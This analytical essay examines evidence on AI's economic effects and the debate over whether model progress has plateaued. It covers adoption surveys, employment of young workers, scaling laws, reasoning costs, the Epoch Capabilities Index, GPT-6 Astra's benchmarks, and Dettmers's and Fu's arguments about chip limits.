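Older Census figures are not comparable with newer ones, because the bureau asked about AI used in "producing goods or services" until November 2025 and has since asked about AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

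The Census figure counts every firm equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Individuals report still more use. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) puts the share of people using generative AI for work at about 41% in November 2025.

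Gallup asks employees how often they use AI. The earlier rows come from two Gallup articles by Andy Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises* and *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*.

| Survey | At least a few times a year | At least a few times a week | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| February 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| August 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% |

Daily use of AI is growing quickly in relative terms, but five in six employees still don't use it every day, and much chatbot use is for looking things up or polishing text.

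### Profits

Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people at companies around the world for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Only 37% said AI had contributed anything to their company's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. The share who said their company was scaling up AI rose from 38% to 44% over that year.

Sceptics will give this more weight than the 80% of respondents who thought AI had made them more productive, and after METR's trial it is hard to disagree. The 37% counts companies that notice any effect, so it would stay the same if the effect doubled at each of them. But the share that both attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and described its value as significant was also flat, at about 6%.

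Nearly three quarters of that 6% had fundamentally redesigned how they do some of their work, compared with a quarter of the rest. McKinsey sells advice on such redesigns, and successful companies may simply have more money to spend on them.

Respondents had also overestimated the effect on jobs. In 2025, 32% expected AI to shrink their company's workforce within a year, and in 2026, 14% said it had. Firms' recent forecasts of their own AI use have been much more accurate. A Bureau of Economic Analysis paper described by TechInformed found that in late 2025 just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

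### Jobs, and the case of young workers

If AI were replacing office workers in large numbers, the mix of occupations should be shifting away from the jobs it can do. The Budget Lab at Yale looked for such a shift over the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. One of its researchers wrote for Brookings that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed remarkably steady.

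Data from 2026 show the same overall pattern. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that since 2022 unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. In Census data, only 5% of firms report any effect of AI on employment, split evenly between gains and losses. A large Danish study found that AI had changed workers' tasks but not their hours or pay.

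The strongest evidence on the other side concerns people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025, and older workers show no comparable gap.

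This gap arose mostly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. The gap is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, and it remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer jobs.

Rising interest rates are a rival explanation. Another Brookings article describes research showing that job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, which fits the rise in rates better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and they list weaknesses in their evidence. The gap shrinks when they account for how much education an occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in their payroll sample.

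Interest rates may well explain why the decline began, but they do not explain well why it grew in 2026. If AI is responsible for part of the gap, models were already replacing some junior work by mid-2026. That would count against the view that they are only search tools, though it would fit the view that they can do tasks but not whole jobs.

### Do small effects mean weak models?

Sceptics are wrong to infer from these figures that models cannot do much valuable work. They argue that firms would otherwise be making money from it, but large gains for some workers can have little effect on output across the economy. As a rough calculation, suppose AI makes the 16% of employees who use it daily 20% more productive on half of their work, and does nothing for anyone else. Output per worker across the economy then rises by 1.6% (0.16 × 0.5 × 0.2), which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary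 growth over a few years. Doubling the gain to 40% raises this to only 3.2%.

The models' weakness may explain some of the low adoption. The best results in Epoch AI's October test met 65% of the requirements on average, and a result like that may save no time once someone has found and fixed the rest. But weakness cannot explain why people with access to the same model adopt it at such different rates. At Microsoft, an engineer's odds of first trying Copilot CLI in a given week were about three times as high if more than a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager had recently used it. Some of that difference may arise because similar people tend to work together, rather than because they influence each other. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, also found that actual use covers only a fraction of what models could feasibly do, although Anthropic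 published the study and has an interest in that conclusion.

Reorganising work takes money and time as well. If writing code takes up a third of the time needed to release a change, halving it saves only a sixth of the total, and less if reviewers then have more to read. SIEPR compares this with the personal computer, which firms bought in large numbers in the 1980s. The returns did not show up in economic statistics until the late 1990s, after firms had retrained staff and changed how they worked.

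McKinsey's fieldwork ended in early June 2026 and the payroll records stop that month, so the figures also don't cover the models released since. The best score on the Remote Labor Index has more than doubled since July.

The economic evidence counts against the strong claim that models available by mid-2026 could already replace office workers in general. Such models would require little reorganisation, so many firms would have adopted them by now. The evidence is much weaker on whether models can do large parts of a job under supervision.

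The four explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations for the period up to the end of 2028:

| Explanation for small effects | What should happen if it is the main one |
|---|---|
| Models are weak | Use keeps rising, but gains per user stay small, even at firms that have redesigned their work. Hiring of young people in exposed jobs recovers. |
| Adoption is slow | Effects grow roughly in step with use and appear first where use is heaviest, as in software. |
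| Reorganising is costly | Profits from AI grow at the few firms that redesign their work and stay flat elsewhere. New firms, with less to reorganise, do better than old ones. |
| The data are old | Measured effects rise sharply during 2027, as surveys begin to cover the models of late 2026. |

Slow adoption, as an explanation by itself, implies only modest change. If daily use keeps rising by six percentage points a year, it will reach 28% in August 2028, and the rough calculation above then gives a gain of 2.8%. The reorganisation argument is the hardest to refute within two years, because PCs took more than a decade to produce clear benefits. The argument that the data are too old can be tested much sooner. If McKinsey repeats its survey in the summer of 2027 and still finds 37%, it will be hard to say that the earlier figures came too soon.

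## GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the claim of a plateau

Economic data from early 2026 is out of date only if models have kept improving since then. In August 2025, many people thought models were reaching a plateau. This can mean that larger pretraining runs add little ability, that benchmark scores stop rising, or that new models are no more useful at work than their predecessors. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a model can set records in mathematics without getting better at office work.

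### Why each gain costs more than the last

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and measured how well each one predicted text. For each token, they took the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model had given to the token that actually came next, then averaged this over a large sample. Researchers call the result the loss, and it measures prediction error. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 100% would have an error of zero. When model size and data grew in the right proportions, the error fell roughly as

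error ∝ C^(−0.05)

where C is the training compute. Ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. Halving the error takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times.

Diminishing returns were therefore part of the scaling law from the start. Progress continued because developers kept multiplying the compute. OpenAI used about 100 times as much for each whole-numbered generation of GPT as for the one before. Under this law, an increase of that size cuts the error by about 21%.

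A small cut in the average error can still bring a large gain in ability. Suppose one token in fifty is a digit in the answer to a sum. A model that guesses among the ten digits has an error of 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) on each of these tokens, while a model that has learned arithmetic has almost none. Averaged over all fifty tokens, learning arithmetic lowers the error by only 0.046, or about 2.3% if the average error was 2. An 11% cut could include nearly five improvements of that size.

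However, the law does not predict which abilities a lower error will bring, so people can accept it whether they expect a great deal or very little from the next model.

### The large model that disappointed

The first reports of slowing progress came in November 2024. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the best-known advocates of scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. By then he was running a rival company with much less money, so he stood to benefit if spending no longer determined which company led. At about the same time, The Information reported on Orion, OpenAI's next large model. Employees who had used it said it improved on earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that it might be no better at coding.

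OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. OpenAI's chief system architect said its training was too large for any single cluster of chips, in remarks that the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood transcribed in *GPT 4.5*. The team had to connect several clusters and was aiming for another tenfold jump in scale. Customers paid $75 per million input tokens, 15 times the price of GPT-4o, and $150 per million output tokens, 10 times the price.

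Chip counts give a rough check on the size of that jump. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, for a total of 3.6 to 16.5 million chip-days. GPT-4 reportedly used 25,000 older chips, each about a third as powerful, for 90 to 100 days, or about 0.8 million H100 chip-days. GPT-4.5 therefore took between 4 and 22 times as much compute. A tenfold increase is only half a generation by OpenAI's past pattern, so people who expected another leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 were expecting more than the scaling law predicted.

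Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI itself thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model Anthropic had released four months earlier. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone*, he calls this "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view.

### GPT-5 and its critics

GPT-5 followed in August 2025, with much higher expectations because of its name. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This*, judged it slightly better than earlier models at some things and worse at others. More than 4,000 users signed a petition asking OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had predicted for years that deep learning would run into limits, called the new model "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". Some forecasters moved their predicted dates for AGI later.

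Newport argued that GPT-3 and GPT-4 owed their improvements to larger pretraining runs. When larger runs began to yield smaller gains, companies turned to post-training, which refines an already pretrained model. He compared pretraining to building a car and post-training to tuning it. Post-training can raise scores on particular benchmarks, but he did not think it could produce large leaps in general ability. Marcus told him that few companies seemed to find the models of 2025 much more useful than those of 2024, regardless of benchmark scores.

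Newport asked only whether AI might stay about as good as it was "for a while". A reader objected that this could be true of language models at most, since human brains prove that something much more capable than the AI of 2025 is possible. The objection is fair for AI in general, but it is irrelevant to whether the companies' current method will produce such a system soon.

Much of the disappointment came from comparing GPT-5 with o3, a strong reasoning model that OpenAI had released only four months earlier. People who already used o3 saw a modest step. Epoch AI found dramatic improvements from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the benchmarks that mattered at the time, as there had been from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

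### GPT-5 was probably a smaller training run

GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). This would make it the first GPT to use less than its predecessor, though OpenAI has not published the training compute for either model. If Epoch's estimate is right, GPT-5's results can't show that a larger pretraining run failed.

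OpenAI had found a cheaper alternative to scaling up pretraining. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Then they learned to make reasoning models by rewarding a model for reasoning its way to answers that pass a check. Epoch AI estimates that this let them reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, developers could match a model that had needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training.

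OpenAI could in principle have applied the new method to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But post-training takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and someone has to design the problems and checks it uses. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, so OpenAI could not easily wait.

OpenAI was also short of chips. You told Transformer that it had about 500,000 at the start of 2025. A training run that continued the old trend would have used about 10^27 FLOP and occupied roughly half of those chips for three months, when OpenAI also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments.

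None of this fully answers the criticism of pretraining. OpenAI chose to spend its compute elsewhere because pretraining had become a poor use of it, which is close to what Newport said. But pretraining might become a good use of compute again after 2025, once developers have exhausted the gains that require less of it. According to one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers were increasing the compute for reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months, and any further growth would take as much compute as growth in pretraining. In September 2025, Epoch AI therefore expected that the pace could not last much more than another year.

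### Toby Ord's argument about longer thinking

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written several essays on AI scaling, made a stronger case for a slowdown. He accepts that models were getting much better, which Newport doubted, but argues that they cannot keep improving in the same way for long.

Training a reasoning model makes its reasoning both better and much longer. Ord separated the two effects by comparing models that wrote similar amounts, and concluded that most of the recent gain came from the added length. Longer reasoning can be very effective. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said in 2024 that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds had helped as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it for 100,000 times as long.

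But longer thinking adds to the cost of every task, whereas a training run is paid for only once. In an invented example, a developer spends $200 million on a better training run and then performs 10 billion tasks with the model, so the improvement costs 2 cents a task. If the developer instead gets the same improvement by making the model think ten times as long, and this raises the cost of a task from 10 cents to $1, the 10 billion tasks cost an extra $9 billion.

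The returns to longer reasoning also diminish. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first full reasoning model, it published a chart in which the score rose steadily each time the thinking time was multiplied, so each equal gain takes several times as much thinking time as the one before. A company that starts with very short answers can increase its reasoning a hundredfold, from 500 tokens to 50,000. Another hundredfold increase would require 5 million tokens per answer and a hundred times as many chips to serve the same customers.

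This makes the plateau claim one about chips. If Ord is right, benchmark scores could keep rising for a year or two and mislead people about how close AGI is, because each new record would depend on spending that few customers could afford.

### Cost and time per task in 2026

The company Artificial Analysis tests models on a set of benchmarks it calls the Intelligence Index, and records what the tests cost. Its results can be used to check Ord's argument against newer models, starting with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Users can choose how much effort the model puts into reasoning. According to Artificial Analysis, it scored 43 at low effort, 52 at medium, 55 at the next two settings and 57 at the maximum. Moving from low to medium effort therefore added nine points, while moving from medium to the maximum added five.

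According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, a task takes Astra 3.6 minutes and costs $1.42 at low effort, but takes 22.2 minutes and costs $6.24 at maximum effort. Ord is right that extra thinking is expensive and has diminishing returns.

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives Anthropic's November model the best score, 65 points, at $26.54 and 44.1 minutes per task. Fable 5.2 scored eight points more than Astra for over four times the cost and twice the time. Its tokens were cheaper than Astra's, but it wrote five times as many. If this were the only comparison, Ord's argument would look very strong.

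Astra's own improvement fits the claim of a plateau much less well. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Astra with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an earlier version of the index, so these scores are not comparable with those above. Astra scored six points higher while writing fewer tokens. On a separate index of coding agents, it gained seven points and used a third as many tokens per task. It also tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on the main index at about 40% of the cost.

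OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for Astra as for Sol, so a task on the main index still cost about 60% more. The higher price may mean that each token takes more computing. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, describes Astra as "lightly looped", meaning that it passes text through some of its layers more than once, which would add computing that token counts don't measure. But a company can also charge more because its product is better. Even if the whole increase reflects computing, 60% is far less than the tenfold rises that Ord's argument is about.

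Prices also fall after a model comes out. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. For some scores, the cost has fallen much faster. Getting 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

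If prices fall 13-fold a year, then after about eleven months an improved model that needs ten times as much thinking will cost no more to run than the old model did originally. A hundredfold increase would take about 22 months to offset, and a task that costs $26.54 today would cost about $2 in a year.

Sceptics can raise three objections to this. Prices fall partly because competing companies accept thinner margins, which doesn't free up chips. Developers may also train small models to do well on well-known benchmarks, so that a cheap model matches an expensive one on those tests but not on other work. And the trend could slow, because it depends partly on better chips, and Dettmers thinks chip designs have little room left to improve.

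Ord's argument therefore explains why the strongest models are expensive at release, and would explain a delay of a year or two between the first AGI and one that ordinary firms could afford. It does not show that progress must stop after one round of longer thinking, which would follow only if software and chips stopped getting more efficient. So far, developers have been able to spend each year's savings on more thinking the next year.

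### Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is a poor guide to whether progress has slowed. Epoch AI notes that most benchmarks become too easy within one to three years, and once models score close to 100%, the scores have nowhere to go. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by joining many benchmarks together. It assumes that a model with ability A will score about

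1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

on a benchmark of difficulty D, where s is how sharply scores rise with ability. Epoch AI fits all the abilities and difficulties at once, using models that took some of the same tests. An old test and a new one can then share a scale as long as some models connect them.

The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. That horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete about half the time.

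Epoch AI drew one straight line through the record-setting non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another through the record-setting reasoning models up to June 2026. The first line rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14.

| Released | Model | Index | Trend for its kind on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 123.0 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 141.0 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 137.6 | 135.6 |
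| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 165.3 |

GPT-4.5 was the best model of its kind and scored slightly above the trend. It disappointed people because o1 was already five points ahead. GPT-5 scored almost exactly on its trend line, in the middle of a period when progress was more than twice as fast as before. If 14 points a year still corresponds to nearly three doublings of the time horizon, the length of tasks that models can handle has been doubling about every four months.

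GPT-5 sits near Epoch AI's trend line, but this is less impressive because Epoch AI fitted the line partly to GPT-5. Astra is a better test, because the line stops at June 2026 and Astra came out in September. Jaeho Lee gives Astra's score as 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new results arrive, and Sol's score rose by about a point between the two sets of figures, so Astra was within about a point of the trend.

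The same data include periods that looked like plateaus at the time. No model beat GPT-4 for almost a year, and then Claude 3 Opus did so by only 0.3 points. After GPT-5, the record rose by just 0.3 points in three months, until Google's Gemini 3 Pro added nearly three more points in November 2025. Judgments of the trend based on one release or a few months of slow progress will often be wrong.

Ord could reply that the index doesn't account for cost, and that several of the record-holders are "Pro" versions, which use extra computing on each question. But that extra computing explains only a small part of the rise. GPT-5.5 Pro scored three points more than the ordinary GPT-5.5, and for earlier models the difference was two points or less. Counting only the ordinary versions, OpenAI's score rose from 150.0 with GPT-5 to 158.7 with GPT-5.5 in eight and a half months, or about 12 points a year.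 GPT-5.4 Mini, one of OpenAI's small models, almost matched GPT-5 seven months after GPT-5's release.

The index still has the weaknesses of the benchmarks it combines. Developers can train for well-known tests and may publish only their flattering scores, though Epoch AI also runs its own tests. The index could also rise steadily without any change in what the benchmarks don't measure.

### GPT-6 Astra

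Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI considered GPT-6 Astra a meaningful approximation of AGI. The strongest support came from two scores reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*: 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a collection of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar games.

GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 83.0% on FrontierMath two months earlier, so the share of problems that OpenAI's best model failed fell from 17% to 2.4%. Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 is less certain. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's announcement and found five altered figures. One was Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score, which dropped from 87.8% to 78%.

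The ARC-AGI-3 result needs more explanation, because it depends on the software around the model. In the standard setup, Astra could keep only the notes it chose to write for itself. In the other, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software compacted long records. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published results for both:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | With hidden reasoning kept |
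|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The lower figure, 62.7%, is the fairer one to compare with other companies' models, and it is still a very large increase. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The setup also doesn't explain most of the 99.9%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that the same kind of change had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, but from a low starting point.

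These results also bear on Ord's argument. When its hidden reasoning was kept, Astra did nearly as well with no reasoning effort as with the maximum, and the run at maximum effort cost the least. A player who understands a game sooner wastes fewer moves, so thinking more about each move can lower the total cost. This may not hold for tasks with no clear end.

ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", and the foundation had said before any model did well that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most work.

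Astra's results give some support to Newport's idea that gains have become narrower. Lee reports that it scored a record 170 on the mathematics version of the Epoch index but 164 on the software version, below Fable 5.1's 167. In OpenAI's own table, Astra is also well behind Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert questions, with 57.2% against 65.0%. But these are differences between very strong models. In August 2025, when Newport wrote, the best model on the general index scored 150.

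### Pretraining, test scores and usefulness at work

The case for a plateau in pretraining is the hardest to settle because companies no longer publish how much compute they use. GPT-4.5 scored above the trend for models of its kind, which suggests that larger runs still helped in early 2025. But they were poor value. Less than seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a much cheaper model without reasoning that scored almost the same. Transformer adds that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model without making it much better than its smaller rivals.

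Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse the pause and probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI now lists pretraining among the "big bets" behind Astra, and Latent Space calls Astra the first model from Stargate, OpenAI's programme of giant data centres. Both statements fit Epoch AI's prediction, but neither gives a compute figure. Josh You did not expect any company to complete a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027, so a run as large as many people expected for GPT-5 may not have happened yet. Growth in pretraining probably paused in 2025 because chips were scarce and improving reasoning was cheaper. People outside the companies do not know whether the returns to pretraining have since declined faster than the scaling law predicts.

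The claim of a plateau was wrong about benchmark scores. Scores were rising faster than before when Newport wrote, and they kept rising at about that rate for at least the next year. Where scores have flattened, as on FrontierMath Tier 4, it is because models now answer nearly every question correctly.

Marcus's remark about companies was about usefulness, and it was reasonable in August 2025. Two months later, the best agent completed only 2.5% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index. That figure has since reached 41.3%. On CoworkerBench, the best single-run score more than tripled between the releases of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. These gains are inconsistent with a plateau, even allowing for better tools.

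But the gains at work are more uneven than the general index suggests. On Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower than Sol, which means that Sol would win about 56% of direct comparisons between their work. Astra took only 24 turns per task, compared with Sol's 45, so it may have stopped too soon. On projects that would last several weeks and involve thousands of files, Astra scored about 90 points higher than Sol, enough to win about 63% of comparisons.

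Early testers at Latent Space were far more enthusiastic. Astra trained and tested other models for them, managed groups of agents and kept long projects on track. They compared it to a junior AI engineer and put its cost at $6 an hour, which matches 33 tokens a second at $50 per million tokens. But they often ran 20 to 50 agents at once, which could bring the total to between $120 and $300 an hour. OpenAI had given them generous early access, and they didn't report how often the work failed.

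Many people will not notice gains of this kind. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, and that the difference appears on long or difficult tasks. Someone who uses a chatbot to tidy up emails may have seen little improvement since 2025, because the older models already did that well. A firm that sends out architectural drawings would have gotten almost nothing usable from an agent in 2025, but by November 2026 it might have been able to use a good part of the work.

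## Tim Dettmers's argument from the physical limits of chips

Models kept improving through 2026, but Tim Dettmers thinks the chips they run on have nearly stopped getting better. He works at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI and is known for his research on quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he objects that people who expect AGI soon treat computation as an abstract idea, though it happens in physical hardware that takes up space and uses energy.

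### Why moving data costs more than calculating

A chip has to move numbers from memory to its arithmetic circuits before it can calculate with them. Smaller transistors make the arithmetic more efficient, but they improve data movement much less. Dettmers says the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. The delay along a plain wire does grow this way, because both resistance and capacitance increase with length, though designers can reduce the effect by adding amplifiers.

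His example is the cache, a small memory on the processor itself. A chip's levels of cache all use the same technology, but the larger levels are slower because they are farther from the arithmetic circuits. By his account, memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area. A manufacturer could easily build a chip with enough arithmetic circuits to do 10^19 FLOP a second, hundreds of times more than today's best, but its memory could not supply data fast enough for it to run at that speed.

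Dettmers applies the same reasoning to the transformer, the design behind most language models. It combines calculation on nearby information with a simple way of bringing in information from farther away, and he thinks it is already close to the physical optimum. He also compares chips to brains, arguing that human brains could not become larger because a pregnant woman could not eat enough to support a larger one. This comparison is weak evidence about the limit for machines, since a data centre can use far more energy than a person can get from food.

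### Memory bandwidth and precision in numbers

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read its memory. Nvidia's B300, a recent AI chip, has 288 gigabytes of memory and can read it at 8 terabytes a second, according to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. The chip can do about 1.5 × 10^16 FLOP a second in 4-bit arithmetic.

Suppose it runs a model that uses all of its 100 billion parameters for every token. To write one token, the chip has to read every parameter. At 16 bits each, the parameters take up 200 gigabytes, so the chip can read them 40 times a second, and a single user gets at most 40 tokens a second no matter how fast the arithmetic is. Lower precision rounds each parameter to one of fewer possible values, which leaves less to read:

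| Bits per parameter | Possible values | Size of the model | Most tokens a second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | 200 GB | 40 |
| 8 | 256 | 100 GB | 80 |
| 4 | 16 | 50 GB | 160 |
| 2 | 4 | 25 GB | 320 |

Halving the number of bits per number doubles the speed, but only two more halvings remain after 4 bits, and rounding each number to one of four or two values loses a lot of information.

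At 4 bits, generating 160 tokens a second for one user takes only about 0.2% of the chip's arithmetic capacity. Companies can use more of that capacity by serving many users together, because the chip can read the parameters once and produce a token for each user. If the chip had to read only the parameters, about 470 users would use all of its arithmetic capacity.

But the chip must also store and read a record, called the key-value cache, of each user's text so far. The parameters leave 238 gigabytes free, or about half a gigabyte for each of the 470 users. If their records fill that space, each user gets only 28 tokens a second, and the chip uses 17% of its arithmetic capacity. If the record of a long agent session takes up 5 gigabytes, only 47 users fit, and the chip uses less than 2% of that capacity.

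More arithmetic capacity speeds up reading a long prompt, because the chip can process many of its tokens together, but it does little to speed up writing the answer. According to Epoch AI, the move from Nvidia's GB200 to its GB300 raised the arithmetic capacity of a rack of 72 chips from 720 × 10^15 to 1,080 × 10^15 FLOP a second, while its memory bandwidth stayed at 576 terabytes a second. SemiAnalysis explains that Nvidia made room for the extra arithmetic circuits by removing many of the high-precision circuits that scientific simulations need. Dettmers expects most future improvements to be trade-offs like this one.

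### Equal steps at rising cost

Dettmers thinks graphics chips reached their best performance per cost around 2018. Since then, he argues, manufacturers have added features that can each help only once. These include 16-bit arithmetic, circuits for multiplying matrices, high-bandwidth memory, faster ways of moving data into place, and finally 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. He considers the list nearly complete, apart from better memory and cheaper ways to package chips. His research examined which low-precision formats work best, and he says Nvidia built the findings into its Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B300.

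The argument assumes that no more such features remain, because a steady supply of one-off improvements would look just like continuing progress. Dettmers has underestimated manufacturers before. As a PhD student, he wrote in a comment as tim_dettmers that memory with a couple of extra layers was almost uneconomic to make because so much of it was faulty, but the B300 has eight stacks of memory, each 12 layers high.

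He also argues that linear progress takes exponentially more resources, as the scaling laws for language models suggest. In physics, for example, increasingly expensive experiments have mostly ruled out theories without explaining dark matter. In AI, he thinks better chips used to offset the growing need for compute. Suppose each equal step in ability takes ten times as much compute. If compute also becomes ten times cheaper between steps, every step costs the same. If chips stop improving, the cost of a training run rises tenfold with each step, from $1 billion to $10 billion, $100 billion and then $1 trillion. In December 2025, Dettmers expected scaling to continue for "maybe one, maybe two more years" and improvements in how the chips in a rack work together to run out in 2026 or 2027.

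This calculation leaves out better algorithms. At the rate Aschenbrenner estimated, they would provide a tenfold step every two years even if chips never improved. Dettmers replies that ideas in the same field overlap, so later ones mostly refine earlier ones. That is plausible, but he gives no measurement of how quickly the returns from new ideas are falling.

Dettmers's own work shows how much software can improve a model's performance. In 2024 he raised a small open model's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, from about 0% to 24%. Much of the gain came from correcting the model's faulty tool calls, for instance by replacing a wrong function name with the closest real one. GPT-4o already scored 25%, so Dettmers could say that he only filled a gap, but Aschenbrenner's forecast relied partly on filling such gaps, which he called unhobbling.

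### Why his AGI includes physical work

Dettmers complains that people in the San Francisco Bay Area leave physical tasks out of their definitions of AGI. He defines AGI as able to do everything humans can, including physical work, which he describes as the largest part of the economy. He doubts that robots will reach that level, because training data from the physical world is too expensive to collect. Factories already have specialised machines that are more precise than a general robot would be. He would also rather fold his own laundry than have a robot do it badly.

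This makes the essay's title easier to defend than it sounds, because a model could outperform experts at nearly all computer work and still not count as AGI. For office work, the case against AGI has to rest on the physical limits of chips and on diminishing returns, and neither establishes how much compute such a model would need. Models might outperform experts at this work within the one or two years of scaling that Dettmers allowed.

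### Dan Fu's reply

Dan Fu replied to Dettmers in an essay called *Yes, AGI Can Happen*, which Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises. Fu teaches at the University of California, San Diego, and leads work on kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips, at Together AI, which rents out computing. He pointed out that leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' theoretical capacity, and inference often uses less than 10%. He expected further gains from designing software and hardware together and from training in 4-bit arithmetic. He also argued that released models reflect older hardware, because clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest chips had barely begun to contribute.

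Raising utilisation from 20% to 40% would double the useful compute from the same chips. The example training run that took 17 days at 40% would take 35 days at 20%. If training compute normally grows 3.2-fold a year, that doubling equals about seven months of growth.

A developer can make this gain only once, because no chip can exceed 100% of its capacity. Even perfect utilisation, which nobody achieves, would multiply useful compute by five, equivalent to about 17 months of growth. Fu is therefore right that utilisation has room to improve, but improving it can't replace better chips for long.

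Inference seems to have more room for improvement, since going from 5% to 100% utilization would be a twentyfold gain, but some of the unused capacity that Fu describes results from the memory bottleneck that Dettmers describes. The chip in the example above used less than 2% of its arithmetic capacity because it was already reading its memory as fast as it could. A better kernel can't change that limit, though software can shrink the users' records or move them between kinds of memory.

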